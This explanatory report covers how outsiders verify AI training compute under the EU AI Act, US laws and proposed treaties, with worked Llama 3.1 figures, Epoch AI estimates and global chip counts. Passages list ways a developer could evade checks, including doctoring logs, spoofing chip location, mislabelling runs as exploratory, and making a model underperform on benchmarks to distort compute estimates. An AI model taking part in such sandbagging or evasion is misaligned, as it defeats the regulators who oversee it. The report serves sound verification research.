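# Verifying Training Compute and Other Strategic AI Quantities from Aggregate and Approximate Measures

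## What is being verified, and what counts as verifying it

Developers train a large AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has become the usual measure of the size of a training effort. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and several proposed treaties would cap it.

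Suppose states agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would know how much compute it used, but a regulator or rival government would not, and the finished model contains no record of it. The outsider could ask the developer for a declaration, add up chip sales, search satellite images for a large enough data center, measure electricity use, or examine the chips' logs.

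The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, adds that an ideal scheme shows one actor that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. The group contrasts aggregate traffic data, which a country might happily share, with the secret Coca-Cola formula. A total such as "FLOP used this year" is more like the traffic data, which accounts for much of the appeal of checking totals. But the Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically valuable information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says that whether states can make an agreement at all may depend on how well they can tell that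 the others are complying.

### The quantities, and why compute is the usual choice

A strategic variable is a quantity that shows how far or how fast a party's AI is advancing. Examples include training compute, chip stock and data-centre capacity. Chip stock is the number of AI chips that a company or country holds. Analysts usually convert it to H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats an oversized data centre as a violation in its own right, alongside an oversized training run.

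Another variable is the split between training and inference (running a finished model). One example claim in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by a group that builds verification tools, is that certain chips do only inference. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out themselves is the hardest of these variables to express in a specific unit. Amodo's examples address it only partly, with a claim about which model is serving a company's internal research.

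*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, notes that a limit on compute can cap either FLOP, an amount of work, or FLOP/s, a speed. Speed is a property of the hardware, so an inspector can check a cap on it by counting the hardware in a single visit. Checking a cap on work requires knowing what the hardware did over months, because work accumulates.

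The Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification on compute:

- Frontier models need it, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because chips in bulk occupy buildings and draw power.
- It is excludable: a state can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms copy easily.
- It is quantifiable.
- Its supply is concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

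Koopmanschap and Barten apply the last point to earlier stages of the supply chain. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

People ultimately care about what a model can do rather than how much compute went into training it. The *Summary* of a longer verification study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. The proxy gets worse over time because better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten build their analysis on this trend. As a compute limit has to come down, smaller facilities become big enough to break it, and they judge that finding hidden facilities is the first task to become infeasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),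 a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, also points out that a state could prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer than X operations to train and still leave open whether X was the right limit.

### Two ways to count training compute

One calculation starts from the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

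A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works out the correction. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of the network, so the convention is to count only their active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10²⁵, thirty times too much.

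The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. It falls well short of 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

Meta published the inputs for both calculations for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes the model a convenient test case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, consistent with the paper's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the hardware calculation, Meta's model card reports 30.84 million H100-hours, and Nvidia lists the chip's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format. The paper reports BF16 utilisation of 38% to 43%, with 41% on 16,384 chips at ordinary text lengths.

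| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours × peak speed, ignoring utilisation | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours × peak speed × 41% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, minus a tenth for lost time | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The hardware estimate is 19% higher than the model-based one, probably mostly because of lost time. The 41% applies only while the chips are training, but the chip-hours presumably also include restarts. The Llama team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period but kept effective training time above 90%, so up to a tenth of the hours were lost.

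The remainder may well come from the six-times rule, which leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others. The computation attention needs grows faster than the length of the text. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for this model per training sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the six-times rule gives. After correcting for both effects, the two estimates agree at around 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The agreement may be partly luck, because the model card doesn't break the hours down and some of them may have gone to fine-tuning after the main run.

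The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has tried to standardise the count. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends the model-based approach where precision matters and suggests the hardware-based one for first screening. It would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, but the six-times rule exceeds that limit for Llama if Nvidia's count is right. The Forum also wants developers to leave out recomputation, where chips repeat a calculation to save memory, and experimental branches that the developer later discards. An outsider reading a power meter can't exclude either, though recomputation matters little for Llama because the team managed without it on sequences of ordinary length. The Forum counts every operation equally at any precision, but an H100's peak at 8 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its peak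 at 16 bits. A verifier who doesn't know which format the developer used is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

The two formulas also differ in how much they rely on the developer's word. Meta released Llama's weights, so anyone can count the parameters, but the token count rests on Meta's statement. For a closed model, both inputs rest on the developer's statements. Outside checks rely on the hardware formula because chips and time leave traces in sales records, buildings and electricity use. Their weak point is utilisation, which an outsider may have to guess. The Llama team could measure changes of 1–2% in its own throughput caused by the midday heat. An outsider who could only guess that utilisation was between 30% and 50% would estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same run.

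### How many chips make how large a run

At 40% utilisation for 90 days, one H100 yields about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The rest is multiplication:

| H100s (or equivalents) | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² | 190 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 111 days |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 11 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 day |

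The smallest size in the table, 16 chips, is the limit in one proposed treaty. Training compute depends as much on running time as on the number of chips, so a cap on hardware translates into a cap on training compute only for an assumed length of run. Running for a year, those 16 chips would reach 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The constant 40% utilisation is also a simplification. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, and a million chips training one model might not sustain 40%.

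### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of mistake

The party that must show it complies is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. They may be a company and its regulator, or two rival states that each play both roles. The pairing affects how much cheating a method has to withstand. MIRI says some tools designed for states would be overkill for domestic regulation, since companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign governments and less willing to break the law.

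Measurement error can decide whether a training run near a legal limit passes. If a law had capped training at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator using the six-times rule (6 × parameters × training tokens) would have passed Llama 3.1 405B, while one multiplying chip-hours by 41% of peak speed would have failed it. A workable rule has to specify the formula and leave a margin for error.

Two rates describe a verification method's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of violations that it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a country has 500 data centres, one of which hosts a forbidden training run, and the test has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test will probably flag that site, but it will also flag about 25 compliant ones, so a flag can justify an inspection but hardly an accusation. Requiring stronger evidence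 before flagging a site would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Speed also matters. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and by that standard, detecting a 90-day run on day 89 is close to useless, even if the detection is certain.

Even a perfect reading covers only the chips the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into three parts. The verifier must confirm that declared work was what the prover claimed, that declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it slightly differently, treating the tracking of newly manufactured chips as a separate task. They find that the eight proposals focus more on policing monitored facilities than on tracking new chips or searching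 for hidden ones. They also expect policing and tracking to be technically solvable today, though this judgement rests on reasoning rather than a trial and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

Another difficulty is that a method's success with today's openly built sites is weak evidence of how well it would work once a rule gave people a reason to evade it. Scher and Thiergart observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the study behind MIRI's summary, that large runs will probably take place in a few large data centres as long as nobody restricts them. Under a ban, a cheat would more likely spread the work out and hide it.

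### Coarse or fine-grained, with or without consent

Coarse verification, such as counting chips or metering a building's electricity, checks a total or an approximate quantity without examining individual computations. Fine-grained verification checks what individual computations were, using records of their inputs, outputs or internal states. These are the ends of a scale, and many proposals fall between them. MIRI mentions three checks at different points on this scale: guessing the type of work from power draw and network traffic, having data centres log what their chips do for later audit, and re-running some of that logged work on hardware that both sides trust. The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is near the fine-grained end. It proposes a system that engineers could quickly retrofit to existing data centres, for use between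 rival states.

Some schemes combine the two. Baker and colleagues describe a design in which the verifier re-runs parts of the declared work to confirm it is genuine, then uses power readings to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

Verification methods that prove more generally also reveal more. The Advisory Board notes that tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors cannot show what happens inside a computation, which limits both what they can prove and what they can reveal. Finer methods could prove more, and Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chips might eventually leave the smallest margins of error. But the Board found no consensus that such hardware mechanisms would work between states. Experts' estimates ranged from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

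Consent is a separate matter. Unilateral means need no cooperation from the party under scrutiny; cooperative means do. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by the permission each requires, and attach ways to evade them:

| Group | Methods | Examples of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means (little or no access) | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Building underground, siting a data centre inside a power plant, shell companies, older chips |
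| Access-dependent (the suspected state must agree) | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Concealing hardware, doctoring logs, moving the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-dependent (requires rules on how manufacturers build chips) | Chip location tracking, chips that report forbidden uses | Spoofing a location, modifying firmware |

Unilateral methods are often coarse, but some are precise, and some methods that require consent are coarse. A meter inside a data centre needs the owner's consent and still gives a coarse reading, while a whistleblower needs no consent from the accused government and may know exactly which model the chips were training. In energy monitoring, access and precision interact. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could approximate the FLOP performed at a site from a reasonably accurate total for the energy reaching it.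 They add that coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and that estimating FLOP from energy use needs more research.

### Five questions for any method

Satellite photographs and cryptographic logs have little in common, so comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

- What does the method measure? Usually this is something other than the strategic variable, such as heat, money or network traffic, and each step of conversion adds error.
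- How large is the error, either as a percentage of the quantity or as detection and false-alarm rates?
- What access does the verifier need: none, a document, a visit, a permanent device, or a change to the chips?
- Can the prover falsify the reading, and at what cost?
- How mature is the method?

This report uses four levels of maturity for verification methods. An idea is only a written proposal. A simulation tests the method on modelled or synthetic data. A laboratory test runs the method on real chips under controlled conditions. Field use means someone relies on the method to check real AI developers or facilities.

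Experience from other fields helps, but it doesn't count towards the last level. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to assess what states report about their nuclear activities, and Nvidia has sold graphics chips whose firmware and drivers detect cryptocurrency mining. Wasil and colleagues cite both as precedents, but say that the real-world effectiveness of some hardware-dependent methods remains undetermined. Baker and colleagues report that many of the technologies they survey have yet to be built or stress-tested. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but how well those would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A method can also be used for years with willing subjects without being tested against anyone trying to cheat, so a high level of maturity doesn't answer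 the question about falsification.

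## Declared training compute, and how outsiders check it

European Union law requires a company that trains a large enough model to tell the European Commission how much compute the training used. American laws rely on the same quantity, mostly to decide which companies they cover. In each case the developer measures the compute itself. Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from whatever the developer has disclosed, and for most of the best-known models those estimates are the only public figures.

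### The EU threshold and the duty to notify

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This puts it in the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

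The working rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it has to keep a running count, because the Commission treats any later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so a model could cross the threshold months after its release.

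The notification gives the training compute to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it. It comes before or during training, early enough for a regulator to act on it, and few other kinds of evidence come that early.

Providers may use either the parameter-based formula or the hardware-based one. The European Commission asks only that providers give a figure that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and that they document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is wide partly because some providers will make their estimates before training ends.

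The 30% tolerance matters for models near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may really be using 1.04 × 10²⁵, and it would have no duty to notify. If the error is within 30%, only an estimate above about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP guarantees that the model exceeds the threshold.

The wide margin makes a verifier's job easier. For Llama 3.1 405B, an outsider who knows the chip-hours but can only guess that utilisation was between 30% and 50% still gets a range for training compute that stays within 25% of its midpoint. So for an ordinary training run, an auditor who knew the chips' number format and had trustworthy chip-hours could check a declaration to roughly the precision the Commission asks for, though the chip-hours are the harder of the two to get.

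A more awkward gap is that only providers that place themselves above the line notify the Commission. A provider that miscounts or cheats and arrives at 9 × 10²⁴ sends no notification. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document compute and training time, among other things, though open-source models below the line are exempt. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for these documents, but it would need some reason to suspect a particular model.

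### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, explains that each request for information must warn the provider of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider could therefore be fined for giving a false compute figure, but only if the Commission discovers that it is false.

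Even with the model's weights, an evaluator would need the provider's own logs to determine the number of training tokens and any compute spent on generating data.

The Commission began using these powers within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about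 safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a check on a compute figure.

Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

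Officials may have queried compute figures in private. The European Commission has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025 and calls them its first tool of choice, but outsiders can't tell whether any provider had to justify its calculations. There is also no formal standard to hold providers to. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Declaring compute is in field use, but as far as the public record shows, checking the declarations is still at the idea stage.

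The number of models to check is growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

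How much the lack of checking matters depends on what the threshold is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to select models for notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations. The EU rule works more or less this way, and a filter can tolerate an error of tens of per cent because other evidence follows. A treaty that capped training compute could tolerate much less error, because exceeding the cap would itself be the violation.

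### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above the threshold were to report their training activities, the security of their model weights and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order also covered owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

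At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A regulator with both declarations could have compared them and questioned a company that reported an enormous cluster but no large model. This reporting never became routine, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finalised it when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule from January 2025, used the same 10²⁶ threshold to define "controlled models". The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

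California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Covered developers must publish reports on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework, but none of them has to file the compute figure. The figure only determines whether the law applies to a company, and each company makes that determination itself. A developer that puts its largest model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under the law and no reason to disclose the estimate. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the rules, but would presumably have to prove the figure in court if the company disputed it.

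New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Like California's law, it doesn't appear to set up any routine check of the compute figure.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What the government receives | Who checks the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The figure and the method behind it | The Commission can, but there is no public sign that it has |
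| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Reports on large models and large clusters | Nobody; the order created no audit |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and risk summaries, not the figure | Nobody routinely |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Nothing until January 2027 | Nobody yet |

For now, American officials have less work because their threshold is higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

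### How counting rules move the total

Two honest developers could train identical models and declare different compute totals, because "the compute used to train a model" has no natural boundary. Denain and Wu point out that before the run that produces the released model, a company uses compute for experiments at various scales, for generating data and for models it never releases. A counting rule has to specify which of these to include in the model's total.

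Recomputation saves memory but adds operations. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass (the stage in which the model makes its prediction), they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission, like the Frontier Model Forum, leaves the extra operations out of the count because they don't make the model more capable. An inspector who measured everything the hardware did would therefore get a total 33% above an honest declaration, which is more than the Commission's tolerance.

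Discarded branches can matter far more. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases one. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, it reports 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP because nothing from the other two is explicitly in the final model, but the building's electricity meter would have recorded three times the energy used to train the released version.

The European Commission reaches a similar result with a different test. It excludes compute that improved the model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. An outsider can hardly apply that test, because it depends on why the company ran each job. A developer that wanted a lower total could label a useful run as exploratory, and the chip logs would look the same. The test will also become harder to interpret as AI systems do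 more of the research, since some lessons may then improve the model without any human learning them.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples that the developer throws away. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on one in ten of them, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, which raises the total from about 6 to about 26.

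Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", widens the range further. For example, a developer could have Llama 3.1 405B write 15 trillion tokens and train an 8-billion-parameter student on them.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The same, plus running the teacher to write the data | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
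| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of 70. The European Commission would use the middle one, because its rules exclude the training of parent models but include the generation of private synthetic data. That puts this small student model over the 10²⁵ threshold. But the Commission excludes generation when the synthetic data is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. On a plain reading, the developer could reduce its total from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²³ by publishing its 15 trillion synthetic tokens, without changing the model. The Forum's brief has no rule for synthetic data or distillation.

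Reinforcement learning raises the same issue. The model attempts problems, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the attempts count as synthetic data, which seems the natural reading of the guidelines, a developer should include the compute used to generate all of them, including the failures. It may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that does the grading.

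Reinforcement learning also makes hardware-based compute estimates less reliable because it can lower utilisation. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory. If half of a run's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at a third of the normal utilisation, an estimator who applied the normal figure throughout would get a total 50% too high. The ±25% range for Llama therefore wouldn't apply to a model trained this way.

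Adding up all training compute is also a problem if training after the main run keeps yielding more capability per operation. Epoch AI argues that the total would then become a steadily worse proxy for capability, and that a future model could far exceed the capabilities a threshold was meant to catch while using a fraction of the compute.

### Estimating a model from outside

Most developers of leading closed models don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from public evidence. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch couldn't confidently rule them out. So even a capable outside group couldn't confidently classify two in five of the models above or near the threshold.

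If a developer has published a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, Epoch AI multiplies them to estimate training compute. Otherwise it may use the number of chips and the length of the training run, as it did to estimate 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. This second method also requires the chips' utilisation, but Epoch had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its database, so for most others the analyst has to assume a typical value.

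Outsiders can also estimate training compute from cost instead of chip counts. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Although this range is ninefold, all of it lies above the EU threshold and does not exceed the American one. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's prices and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so close to the EU threshold that an overestimate of 10% would change whether the model exceeds it.

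When even these clues are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark with a published score, Epoch takes models whose training compute is known, plots their scores against that compute, and fits an S-shaped curve to the points. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models score higher for the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

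Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, by withholding those figures and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
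| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Qwen2.5 72B's actual training compute was under the EU threshold, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was well over it. An error of this size makes the method nearly useless for auditing a declaration. If a company declared 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the estimate was 6 × 10²⁵, the gap would be within the method's usual error. Only a discrepancy of around fivefold would be hard to attribute to the method's error, and even that wouldn't prove the declaration false, because the company might have found a more efficient way to train.

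A developer could also distort the estimate. Every input except the benchmark scores comes from the developer's disclosures, and the developer could lower those scores by making its model underperform on the tests outsiders use. Nobody has tried the method on a developer known to be hiding its compute, so the method's track record comes from companies that had little to gain by misleading Epoch.

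Epoch AI labels each estimate high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Only nine of the 33 models are labeled high-precision, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and infers only that they probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The label describes how detailed the inputs are, not whether anyone has confirmed them. For example, Epoch AI rates its Grok-3 estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP high-precision based on the model's training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its head, Elon Musk.

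### Grok 4, GPT-5 and the models since

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation, that would take some 350 million H100-hours. The estimate is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, and Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty". An independent reading from the data centre's power supply could serve as a cross-check. Epoch AI's published estimates of Grok 4's electricity use and carbon emissions can't, because they were calculated from the same chip-hours.

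Even so, a coarse estimate like the one for Grok 4 is good enough when a model is far above a threshold. Grok 4 would still reach the American threshold if its true training compute were a fifth of the estimate, and it would fall to the European one only if the estimate were fifty times too high.

GPT-5 is a harder case. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Epoch says OpenAI concentrated on the stages after the main run and, under market pressure, released the model before scaling those stages further. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A verifier monitoring OpenAI's chips would therefore have seen activity increase even though the legally relevant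 figure fell.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle which rules apply to GPT-5 either. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is off by the benchmark method's average factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as high as 1.4 × 10²⁶. GPT-5, which used less compute than GPT-4.5, could then fall on either side of the American threshold. OpenAI knows which side it falls on, but outsiders can't determine this from the evidence here.

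In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. As of October 2026, there also seems to have been no public estimate for any closed frontier model released that year, such as Anthropic's Mythos. This is probably because developers disclose too little about parameters, data or chips for outsiders to estimate compute, and it shouldn't be taken as a sign that training runs have stopped growing. Epoch AI also doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, which make up much of the current frontier. These models spend extra compute working through each answer, so they may score higher than their training compute would suggest.

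So the estimates are weakest for the newest models, where a verifier would most want them, and they depend on disclosures that developers can stop making at any time. A company's total computing capacity is harder to conceal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five leading developers, which at least gives an upper bound on how large a model each could have trained.

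## Counting the world's AI chips

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who owns its chips, but it reports its revenue every quarter, and its largest customers report what they spend. From records like these an outsider can draw up a rough balance sheet for the whole world:

chips produced − chips traced to known owners = unexplained remainder

If both numbers on the left are correct, nobody can be hiding more chips than the remainder. The verifier can calculate this limit without finding any hidden chips or asking any government for permission.

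### Chips produced

TSMC prints the circuits of most leading AI chips with ASML's machines. It then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron in a packaging process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

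No AI agreement puts inspectors there yet, so existing counts start from revenue. In its fiscal year 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits revenue like this among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its price. The count depends heavily on that price, since $102.3 billion would mean 3.4 million chips at an average of $30,000 each, but 2.6 million at $40,000.

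Epoch AI checks its chip estimates against the supply of parts. It estimates how many processor wafers and how much CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory suppliers produced each quarter, and what share of each its estimated chips would have used. If the chips needed more packaging than TSMC could provide, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

In the resulting database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after taking Amazon's disclosures into account. The database covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It doesn't subtract retired chips, so the total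 includes chips that their owners have scrapped or claim to have scrapped.

### Chips with known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten take their balance from Epoch AI's ownership data. They count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips as traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

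The figures given in "chips" are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a *New York Times* figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, close to the 1.12 million above. An Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one, so an inspector looking for the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents might need to find 1.8 million B200s or 14 million A100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases the conversion on chips' speeds at 8 bits rather than 16, but the ratio is about the same for most chips.

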